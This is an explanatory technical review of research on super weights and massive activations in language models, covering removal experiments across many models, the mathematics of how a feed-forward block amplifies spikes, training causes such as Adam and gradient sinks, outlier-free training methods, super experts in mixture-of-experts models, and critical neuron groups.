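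Slightly enlarging the weight seemed to help. Multiplying it by the best factor for each model raised average accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama 7B, and by 0.1 points or less in Llama 13B, Llama 30B and Mistral 7B. But the team chose the factors that scored highest on these same tests, so gains this small could easily be due to chance.

If the weight is −1.9, halving it is a change of 0.95. A bound of 0.01 would let it change by only about half a percent, far less than the changes Llama-7B tolerated. The collapse must begin between half the normal value and zero, but the paper gives no numerical threshold.

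This is good evidence that a tightly bounded change to the super weight alone would not destroy Llama-7B's fluency, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. The team changed only the super weights, whereas an online update may change every weight at once. They also measured only accuracy on standard tests, not subtler changes in behaviour.

Subramanian and colleagues tried a much smaller change, moving weights by 0.0001. They measured how much this changed the loss for five candidate super weights from each layer and for random weights. Moving the candidates changed the loss 3.39 times as much as moving random weights on average, and 72 times as much in the most extreme case.

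The paper concludes that super weights are 3 to 72 times as sensitive as random positions, but the median ratio was 1.09. In half of the comparisons, the candidate super weight mattered at most 9% more than a random weight, and a few extreme cases produced the high average. Curvature estimates followed the same pattern, with a median ratio of 0.86 and a maximum of 74.5.

The low medians may partly result from how the team chose the candidates. The team took five from every layer, far more than the handful of weights whose removal is known to wreck a model, so most were probably ordinary. The experiment does show that a few positions can be very sensitive to tiny changes as well as to removal, but not whether these are the true super weights.

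### Removal tests in ten models

Subramanian and colleagues also repeated the removal experiment in ten models. For five of them, they credit Yu and colleagues in their results table for the coordinates of the weights. For the other five, they set the two largest down-projection weights to zero.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
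|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known coordinates** | | | | | |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| **Largest weights** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
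| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% | 85.8% |

All five models with known coordinates collapsed. OLMo 7B collapsed after losing only two of the four super weights in the original list. In OLMo 1B, removing both super weights multiplied perplexity by about 3,700, while *Superweight Surgery* reported a factor of about 166 for removing one. The two tests used different text samples, but the gap suggests that losing the second weight greatly increases the damage.

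OLMo 7B also shows how a multiple-choice test can fail to reveal that a model has collapsed. Its perplexity rose to 42,024, yet it still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. To get a question right, the model only has to assign the correct option a higher probability than the other three, and it can do this even when all four probabilities are extremely low. A developer who checked an updated model only with tests like this could miss that it no longer writes sentences.

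The source of the Llama 3 8B coordinates is unclear. Subramanian and colleagues attribute them to Yu and colleagues, but neither the table in the original paper nor the copy in Apple's online summary of the research includes that model. The coordinates may come from the paper's code repository, where *Superweight Surgery* got its own. Regardless of their source, removing those three weights destroyed the model.

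In the five models with null results, the team removed the two largest weights, which were not known to be super weights. This tests only whether those particular weights matter. The results therefore don't establish the claim in the 2026 paper's abstract that the damage from removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

In the original experiment, Llama-7B's super weight was not its largest weight, and removing thousands of other large weights did almost nothing. Someone who tested Llama-7B by removing its two largest weights could therefore have found no effect and wrongly concluded that it had no super weight. The same mistake could have happened with any of the five models. In an appendix, Subramanian and colleagues themselves say that large size is not enough to identify a super weight, and that the spike search may find critical weights that a ranking by size misses.

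Their comparison between models is also evidence against using size to find important weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo 1B, but removing them had no effect. The paper is inconsistent about how the team chose the OLMo weights. Its methods section describes ranking weights by size, while its results table attributes the choice to coordinates found from activation spikes. If ranking by size did find OLMo's super weights, the method works for some models but not reliably.

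There is also direct evidence that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the five, has a small set of critical weights. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* reports experiments that ranked weights in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B by size, by gradient, or by the product of the two, and then removed some of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing about 1,500 weights with extreme products, or one in every two million, brought scores on most of the tests close to zero. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone did much less harm.

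Llama 3.2 3B therefore contains a tiny set of 1,500 weights that it can't function without, even though removing its two largest weights had no effect. But a set that size is very different from a single super weight. The direct way to look for a super weight would be to run the spike search on this model and the other four, then remove the candidates it finds.

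## How can one weight affect everything the model does, and why does training produce it?

A super weight affects every later prediction largely because its block uses it to create a massive activation, which the residual stream carries through most of the model. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced this path in Llama and Qwen models. They call the massive activations "spikes".

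### How an early block amplifies its input

In a feed-forward block, let gᵢ and uᵢ be row i of the gate-projection and of the up-projection, and let Wₖᵢ be the entry in row k and column i of the down-projection. For a normalised input x, the block's output in hidden dimension k is

F(x)ₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

Sun and colleagues found that for the tokens that develop spikes, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Dropping it gives

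F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ Wₖᵢ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx, where Uₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

Each term contains x twice, so the output is quadratic. And because xᵀUₖx is a single number, swapping the rows and columns of Uₖ does not change it. We can therefore replace Uₖ with the symmetric matrix Sₖ = ½(Uₖ + Uₖᵀ):

F(x)ₖ ≈ xᵀSₖx

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. To compute xᵀSₖx, take the component of x along each eigenvector, square it, multiply it by the eigenvalue, and add up the results. In the spike dimensions, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Call it κ, and call its eigenvector s (with length 1). Then

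F(x)ₖ ≈ κ(s·x)² = κ · d · cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s. The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives x a length of √d. (The paper prints this line as κ√d · cos θ, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

Suppose κ = 1 and d = 4,096. A vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, so the block adds about 1 to dimension k. For a vector with a cosine of 0.8, it adds about 2,600. The block therefore adds a very large value for the few tokens whose vectors point along s and almost nothing for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the spike dimensions have nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in a fixed ratio.

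The formula also shows what a super weight does. In the spike dimensions, Sun and colleagues found a few unusually large down-projection entries, whose matching rows gᵢ and uᵢ point in almost the same direction. If one such entry dominates the sum, then

κ ≈ Wₖᵢ · ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖uᵢ‖

so setting Wₖᵢ to zero removes the amplifier. This may also be why the known super weights are all in down-projections. The rows gᵢ and uᵢ each have thousands of entries that share the work, but only one number connects intermediate number i to dimension k.

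The locations also match. Sun and colleagues found the spike in block 4 of Llama 2 7B and block 8 of Llama 2 13B, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. These are the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3, counting from zero, where Yu and colleagues found those models' super weights.

The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block can contribute to the spike along with the down-projection. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in the layer of Qwen3-4B where the spike appears, the learned scales of this RMSNorm enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward weights then account for most of the amplification.

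### Why the spike appears on the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of exactly one. Its attention output is therefore a fixed matrix times its own normalised vector, whatever text follows. Training can shape that matrix so that it turns almost any first token's vector towards s. When Sun and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens in first position, 31,887 of them spiked, though they rarely spiked in other positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed since the start of training.

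Full stops and line breaks can spike later in a text because many heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves. This puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token, which can attend only to itself.

### The spike's path through the model

Block 4 of Llama 2 7B adds the spike to the residual stream, and later blocks barely alter it because their own outputs in the spike dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, block 62 cancels the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This explains why An and colleagues also found very large down-projection weights in the last two layers. In total, 58 of the model's 64 blocks receive a vector that contains the spike.

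RMSNorm rescales the vector before it reaches each of those blocks, so none of them receives the spike at full size. For example, in a toy stream with two tokens and d = 4, an early block might add spikes to the last two dimensions in a ratio of two to one.

| | Stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Token A, no spike | (3, −1, 0, 0) | (1.90, −0.63, 0, 0) |
| Token B, no spike | (−2, 4, 0, 0) | (−0.89, 1.79, 0, 0) |
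| Token A, with spike | (3, −1, 800, 400) | (0.007, −0.002, 1.789, 0.894) |
| Token B, with spike | (−2, 4, 1,000, 500) | (−0.004, 0.007, 1.789, 0.894) |

Without the spikes, the next block receives quite different vectors for A and B. When the spikes are present, RMSNorm removes nearly all of that difference, even though B's spikes are 25% larger than A's. This is how a massive activation acts like a stored constant, as the experiments that replaced it with its average suggested.

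The same arithmetic may explain why Llama-7B kept working when Yu and colleagues halved its super weight. Halving A's spikes to 400 and 200 gives (0.013, −0.004, 1.789, 0.894), almost the same input as before, while removing them gives a very different one, (1.90, −0.63, 0, 0). Later blocks receive a very different vector only once the spikes shrink to roughly the scale of the ordinary entries.

This protection is incomplete. A super weight may feed only one of several spike dimensions, and halving only A's first spike changes the vector's direction, giving (0.011, −0.004, 1.414, 1.414). The spike also doesn't protect other tokens. No huge value dominates their vectors, so changes to the weight's small contributions there pass through normally.

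### How attention heads use the constant

After normalisation, a spiking token's vector is close to zero everywhere except at the spike entries, so an attention head computes nearly the same key from it in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys, which makes the spiking token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that in Llama and similar models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

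A sink is useful because softmax forces every head to distribute all of its attention, even when no token is relevant. If the sink's score is 7 and 100 other tokens each score 0, the sink gets 92% of the attention. Sink tokens also tend to have very small value vectors, as Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) observed in their own models in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. With 92% of its attention on a value close to zero, the head adds very little to the stream, so the sink effectively turns the head off.

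This makes it puzzling that the sinks in Llama-7B persisted after Yu and colleagues removed the super weight. They may have persisted because the removal shrank the massive activation by only 75%, leaving it large enough to dominate the normalised vector.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

Spikes and sinks usually occur together, but Sun and colleagues argue that neither requires the other. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, "sink heads" is the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token.

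| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalising attention inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

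Changing the normalisation made the spikes 7 to 40 times smaller but left many sinks. DynamicTanh squashes each entry of the vector separately, so a huge entry can't shrink the others, yet models using it still developed sinks through some other mechanism. Training only on predictions with a long preceding text removed most of the sinks, but the largest activation grew tenfold.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by factors that the model computes from the token's current vector, so the model can switch a head off directly. This removed most of the sinks and nearly all of the spikes. When the gates had fixed values, more than 40% of heads remained sinks, which suggests that the model needs a switch that responds to the text.

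Spikes can also form without the quadratic amplifier. When Sun and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with simple linear layers or more attention, activations still reached 600 to 700, but they built up gradually over several layers. Such a model may have no single weight that controls the spike, though the study didn't remove weights to test this.

### Why outliers line up with single dimensions

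The amplifier explains how a trained model produces a spike, but not why an amplifier develops during training. It is also unclear why the spikes fall on individual hidden dimensions, since the dimensions should be interchangeable. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the outputs would stay the same, but each spike would spread over many dimensions.

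Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited arithmetic precision as causes, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models.

Plain gradient descent changes weight i by −ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. Adam changes it by roughly

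−η · mᵢ / √vᵢ

where mᵢ is a running average of the weight's gradient and vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore moves as fast as one whose gradient is always 1.

Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient at the first step is (1, 0). Adam moves by η in the first coordinate, just as gradient descent does. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Gradient descent still takes a step of length η, but Adam now moves by η in both coordinates, so its step is 41% longer. A follow-up post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, extends this to a whole training run. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it, and then undo the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but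 Adam gives a different one.

The post also notes that the Anthropic team, which studied a model with 200 million parameters, did not definitively establish the cause. McClendon and colleagues have since measured Adam's effect more directly in the Pythia models, by testing whether the loss makes the weights behind each large dimension grow faster than weight decay shrinks them. With the raw gradients, the growth rate is about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, growth exceeds decay for the large dimensions but stays near zero for random ones. Adam's rescaling therefore seems to sustain the outliers, although these measurements couldn't predict which of the large dimensions would remain large until the end of training.

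### How a large activation protects training

Adam doesn't explain why a huge value would help the model in the first place. The explanation that Chen and colleagues propose lies in backpropagation, the process that computes the gradients. (This is Yihong Chen, not the Chen of the survey of maximum activations.)

Attention weights carry gradients backwards as well as information forwards. If later token t gives token s an attention share a_ts, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t, then the gradient at the value vector of s is

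Σₜ a_ts gₜ

Suppose each of 2,000 later tokens gives the first token half its attention, and their gradients are all the same. The first token then receives 1,000 times that gradient, while a token that gets 0.1% of their attention receives twice that gradient. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in six models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

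RMSNorm can weaken this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. If h is the token's vector in the stream and x is its normalised version, then

‖gradient at h‖ ≤ γ_max · ‖gradient at x‖ / rms(h)

where γ_max is the largest learned scale and rms(h) is the root-mean-square of the entries of h. Making h 1,000 times larger leaves x unchanged but makes this limit 1,000 times smaller. Growing a massive activation is therefore a cheap way to stop the first token's gradient from destabilising training.

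If this is right, weakening the gradient by other means should make the massive activations smaller. To test this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), where C is a learned constant. This mainly affects sink tokens, whose value vectors are small. They trained models with 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, using the same data, optimiser and settings as for unmodified models. In the smaller model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to about 6 times. The massive activations shrank at both sizes, but the sinks remained.

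The multiplication also shrinks the values that the model uses to make predictions, which could have caused the change. The team therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model in which the values stayed the same and only their gradients shrank. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount. This is good evidence that gradients help create massive activations, at least in small Llama-like models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data, the optimiser and numerical precision may also contribute.

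### What limits their size

The gradient account explains why an activation should be large, but it gives no reason for growth to stop. McClendon and colleagues attribute the limit to weight decay. Let m be the size of the massive activation, which in the first part of training is roughly proportional to the size of the weights that produce it. Weight decay pulls those weights back with a force proportional to λm, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. If the push from the loss weakens as the activation grows, as c/m for some constant c, then growth stops when

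c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

This gives the λ^(−1/2) scaling that the team measured, but it isn't an independent prediction because they inferred the c/m form from the same measurements.

They also tested weight decay by continuing to train a 51-million-parameter model from near its peak. At the same constant learning rate, the typical activation kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling. In 7-billion-parameter experiments by Sun and colleagues, turning weight decay off also raised the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity worsened slightly, from 10.1 to 10.4.

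Which dimensions become large depends on the random seed, as the three versions of Pythia-410m showed. McClendon and colleagues found that these dimensions together contribute to the attention sink. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m's training, removing any one of the three main dimensions reduced the attention on the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08. By the end of training, these three accounted for 99% of the sink token's squared length, up from 55%, so longer training may make a model depend on fewer dimensions.

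### Can a model do without outliers?

Removing massive activations from a model that has learned to rely on them can destroy its performance, but we can't infer from this whether a model could train equally well without ever developing them.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and it developed almost no outliers. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that rescales each weight matrix's update as a whole; gave each RMSNorm one learned scale instead of one per dimension; and added a learned projection to spread out large values from the token vectors. Their measure of outliers, excess kurtosis, is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme. It was 0.04 in their model, compared with up to 1,818.56 in standard ones. With 4-bit rounding,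 their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The new method had a training overhead of only 2%.

This is strong evidence that outliers can be avoided, but the three changes were made together, so it doesn't show how much Adam contributed to them. The better score after rounding may not be due only to the missing outliers. *Beyond Outliers* compared six optimisers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that kurtosis did not predict how well models trained with different optimisers tolerated rounding.

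Training can also penalise outliers directly. *TWEO* does this by adding a term to the loss, without changing the architecture. This reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20, and models trained with 8-bit numbers performed about as well as a standard 16-bit baseline.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers serve a necessary function that something else could also serve. A huge entry makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, so the model can use it to control their size. In one of their models, the learned scale for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, while most other scales were close to 1. In the first toy example of RMSNorm, where an entry of 1,000 became 2, a scale of 0.004 would reduce that 2 to 0.008. The outlier would still shrink the other entries while contributing very little itself.

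The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, tested this on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. They kept the total number of parameters constant when they changed the design.

| Change | Final loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 6,000 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 |
| Activations capped at 100 | Training failed | – |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 2.216 | 73 |
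| Gated attention | 1.957 | 2,800 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 1.960 | 10 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 1.951 | 430 |

Capping the activations at 100 made training fail, but a model with gated attention tolerated a cap of 10 with almost no degradation. Gated normalisation, which adds a similar gate after each RMSNorm, lowered the loss further. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, it raised the average score on eleven benchmarks to 54.8, from 52.7 with gated attention alone. Qiu and colleagues used Adam throughout, so extreme outliers are not inevitable with Adam.

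Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh results conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, whose model did as well with DynamicTanh as with RMSNorm. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at a rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model was stable only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline, so they may never have reached the rates at which training with DynamicTanh becomes unstable.

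Smaller activations don't necessarily mean less sensitive weights. In another variant, Qiu and colleagues multiplied the stream by a learned scale for each dimension just before RMSNorm. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly. However, in a larger model with the same change, one scale grew to 7.19, so the model could still produce a large value inside the normalisation step. The outlier had partly moved from the activations into a stored weight. The team didn't report how changing that weight affects the model.

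Another proposed function is robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a large activation moves a network's internal vectors away from the points where its behaviour changes abruptly, so small disturbances have less effect. They also found massive activations in image classifiers that aren't transformers. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero cut accuracy from 63% to 26% and the share of predictions that survived a small, deliberate disturbance from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. But a model that has lost most of its accuracy may be fragile for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that the activations' function is robustness.

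Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream holds both intermediate work and the answer that the model finally reads out. Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, separates these into a scratch stream for intermediate work and a protected stream for the answer. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch stream, but they can only add to the protected stream, which by the end of training is the only one the model uses for its predictions. If the double role causes outliers, the protected stream should have none.

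Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, and compared models matched for size, data, optimiser, number of training tokens and final loss. The table gives the results for the larger size. "Outlier size" compares the average magnitude of the largest dimension with that of the median dimension. "First-token concentration" compares the largest dimension's magnitude on the first token with its average over all tokens.

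| Model and stream | Outlier size | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Ledger, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, protected stream with fewer additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected stream developed an outlier that was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty six times as large on additions to the stream concentrated the outlier further. The smaller models gave similar results. Vemula concludes that the model needs this feature and rebuilds it wherever the answer is read out.

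A simpler possible explanation is that the protected stream inherited its outlier from the scratch stream instead of rebuilding it. The protected stream receives its contents from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as an exact copy, and both streams have their outlier in dimension 22. The scratch stream still feeds attention blocks through RMSNorm, so the usual reasons for an outlier still apply there. Vemula also trained only one model per configuration, and all of them were small. The standard model with normalised queries and keys is evidence against the claim of necessity, because it reached about the same loss with no concentration on the first token.

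## Do all models have such weak points, and does testing weights one at a time find them?

The super weights described so far come from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. Since they use most of their weights on only part of the text, these models might seem less likely to depend on any single weight.

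### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward blocks, the experts, replace the single large block in most or all layers. A router decides which experts handle each token. It multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix, applies softmax to give each expert a share, and keeps only the k largest shares. The layer then adds this to the residual stream:

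Σᵢ Gᵢ · Fᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here Gᵢ is the share of expert i and Fᵢ(x) is its output. If four experts have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2, the layer runs only the first two and computes 0.5·F₁(x) + 0.3·F₂(x). Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

### Super experts

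In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts with extreme outputs in the layers where massive activations form. They call an expert "super" if its largest output is in the top 0.5% and exceeds a tenth of the model's maximum. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth is 63.5. The team then made each model skip its super experts whenever the router chose them.

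| Model | Experts | Super experts | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 70.2% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 1 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 67.8% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 75.6% | 1.8% |

Skipping the same number of random experts made almost no difference. The first three models' scores are averages over nine tests, mostly multiple choice. DeepSeek-R1 was evaluated on five harder tests of science, mathematics and coding. On a similar set, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score in reasoning mode fell from 69.4% to 4.0%.

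Perplexity can miss a loss of fluency. Without its super experts, DeepSeek-R1 still had a lower perplexity than the intact DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it solved none of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which it had scored 79%, and its answers trailed off into repetitions of "the". A perplexity test gives the model the correct preceding text at every position. When the model generates its own text, each mistake becomes part of what it has to continue, so the effects of moderate damage can build up until the output is nonsense.

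The comparison with random experts is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Each layer has one shared expert and 256 ordinary ones, so a random draw will rarely include a shared one. Part of the damage may come simply from removing components used for every token. However, the team also skipped ten experts in the last layer, including a shared one, and the model did not start repeating itself.

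The few super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B can matter so much because the router gives them exceptionally high scores for the first token, whatever the text, and spreads other tokens more evenly. The super experts in layers 1, 2 and 3 then build up the massive activation in three steps. When Su and colleagues skipped all three, the massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90%. In Llama-7B, by contrast, removing the super weight left part of the massive activation in place, and the attention sinks survived.

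An extreme output alone doesn't make an expert important. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has experts with very large outputs in its last layer, but skipping three of them left perplexity at 8.71.

### Single weights in mixtures of experts

Skipping an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B removes millions of weights, a much larger change than removing a single weight. Su and colleagues therefore also traced the extreme output of each of the model's three super experts to one weight in its down-projection. All three weights write to hidden dimension 940. When all three were set to zero at once, the model began to solve a simple equation and then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" over and over.

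Wesel identified weights in the same three experts and also found that removing them made the model incoherent. But the three other mixture-of-experts models tested still wrote coherent text after their candidate weights were removed, even though they had activation spikes too. The spikes that remained after the removals appeared at the input or the output of a down-projection but never at both, so no single weight there could account for them.

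These results come from a company blog post, and its explanation for why Qwen3 is different is an untested hypothesis. Training a mixture of experts usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from sending too many tokens to the same expert. According to Wesel, Qwen3 computes this penalty over a whole training batch, while the other models compute it over small parts of a batch. The whole-batch penalty is looser and may let experts specialise more, so that no other expert duplicates what each one does. Testing this would require expensive training runs.

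The router scores are a reason to doubt the hypothesis. A super expert mainly needs to receive the first token, which is only one of 2,048 in a typical test passage, so sending it there would hardly increase even a strict load-balancing penalty. Wesel also suggests that the optimiser may matter, since Moonlight, one of the unaffected models, was trained with Muon. Park and colleagues also used Muon for their model, which has almost no outliers, but they made two other changes.

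The two studies describe different symptoms in Qwen3. Su and colleagues report that the damaged model keeps writing until it reaches its maximum length, and suggest that it can no longer detect where a text should end. In Wesel's tests, however, the damaged model often ended its message immediately at normal settings, and produced nonsense only when the sampling was much more random. The weights are clearly important, but it is too early to say that their function is to control when the model stops.

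### Searching for groups of neurons

Removing weights one at a time can also miss a weak point if several parameters can substitute for one another. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical groups of parameters in 21 dense models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Their unit is the neuron, which they define by its layer and its position in that layer. A neuron is an activation, a number the model computes, and not a weight. Masking a neuron sets it to zero. If the neuron is an output of a down-projection, this has the same effect as zeroing the entire row of weights that produces it, which is 8,192 weights in Llama 3.2 1B.

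The search has two stages. The first ranks the neurons, and the second masks them in order:

1. Run the model on a 30-token passage and record every neuron's activation.
2. Add random noise to the token vectors and run the model again. Do this 100 times, and score each neuron by the average absolute change in its activation.
3. Mask the neuron with the highest score, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, measuring perplexity each time.
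4. Stop when perplexity reaches ten times its original value.

This takes far less work than testing every possible group, but it relies on two assumptions stated in the paper: neurons that respond strongly to noise tend to be the ones the model needs, and the most critical neurons are near the top of the ranking. The search also keeps every neuron it masks, so if the first and third neurons on the list are critical and the second is irrelevant, the reported group will contain all three.

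The search found a group of 3 to 45 neurons in each of the 21 models. Most were in down-projections in the first or last few layers. The paper reports finding the same group from any passage longer than about ten tokens, including passages in five languages. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, masking three to seven neurons reduced scores on all seven benchmarks to zero.

The damage varied enormously between models. Masking three neurons in Google's Gemma 7B raised its perplexity from 10 to 6 × 10²¹, while masking 45 in Qwen2.5 32B raised it from 7.4 to 101. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one, they found no group in Qwen2.5 32B that could cause it, even among the top 1,000 neurons. The claim that every tested model has a tiny critical group therefore depends partly on how large an increase counts as collapse.

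The paper's fractions, such as 3 neurons out of 1.1 billion, also need caution. Its figures for Llama 3.2 1B imply about 62 million neurons, but the matrices in the model's 16 layers have fewer than 400,000 outputs per token in total. The paper may have counted each token position separately.

### Why individual effects don't add up

For two models, Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons. The clearest example is the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has a normal perplexity of 17.9. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, predicts the effect of masking all four neurons from all the measurements for groups up to a given size.

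| Neurons masked | Perplexity, lowest to highest | Prediction for all four |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 19.6 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 23.4 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 38.3 |
| Four | 1,585,571 | – |

The predictions use the average penalty, which is the logarithm of perplexity, because the penalties from independent changes add up. Masking the four neurons separately raises the penalty by 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011, for a total of 0.091. The predicted perplexity for masking all four together is therefore 17.9 × e^0.091, or about 19.6. Masking them together actually raises the penalty by 11.4, about 126 times the predicted rise.

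Testing pairs of weights helps little. Some pairs do slightly more harm than the sum of their individual effects, but adding all of this extra harm raises the predicted perplexity only to 23.4. Testing every group of three raises the prediction to about 38, which would still suggest that the model keeps working. Llama 3.2 3B behaves similarly. Its normal perplexity is 13.5, the worst group of three raises it to 30.2, and all four weights together raise it to 386,563. An early sign of this pattern came from GPT-2, where disabling one outlier dimension had little effect but disabling six severely damaged its performance.

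RMSNorm offers a possible explanation. Suppose a token's vector has four spikes of 500, while its ordinary entries have a combined length of 60. The total length is about 1,002, and RMSNorm divides by it. Removing one, two or three spikes makes the normalised ordinary entries 1.15, 1.41 or 1.99 times as large as before. Removing all four makes them 16.7 times as large, because no spike remains to add to the length. The spikes are therefore redundant, and the input to later blocks changes drastically only when the last one is removed.

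Llama 3.2 1B seems to have four such spikes. Su and colleagues found four super weights in its layer 1, which write to hidden dimensions 400, 698, 1159 and 2029. When they set all four weights to zero, the model answered a simple equation with strings of meaningless syllables. These four dimensions could well be the four critical neurons, but this is unconfirmed because Qin and colleagues don't list the positions of their neurons.

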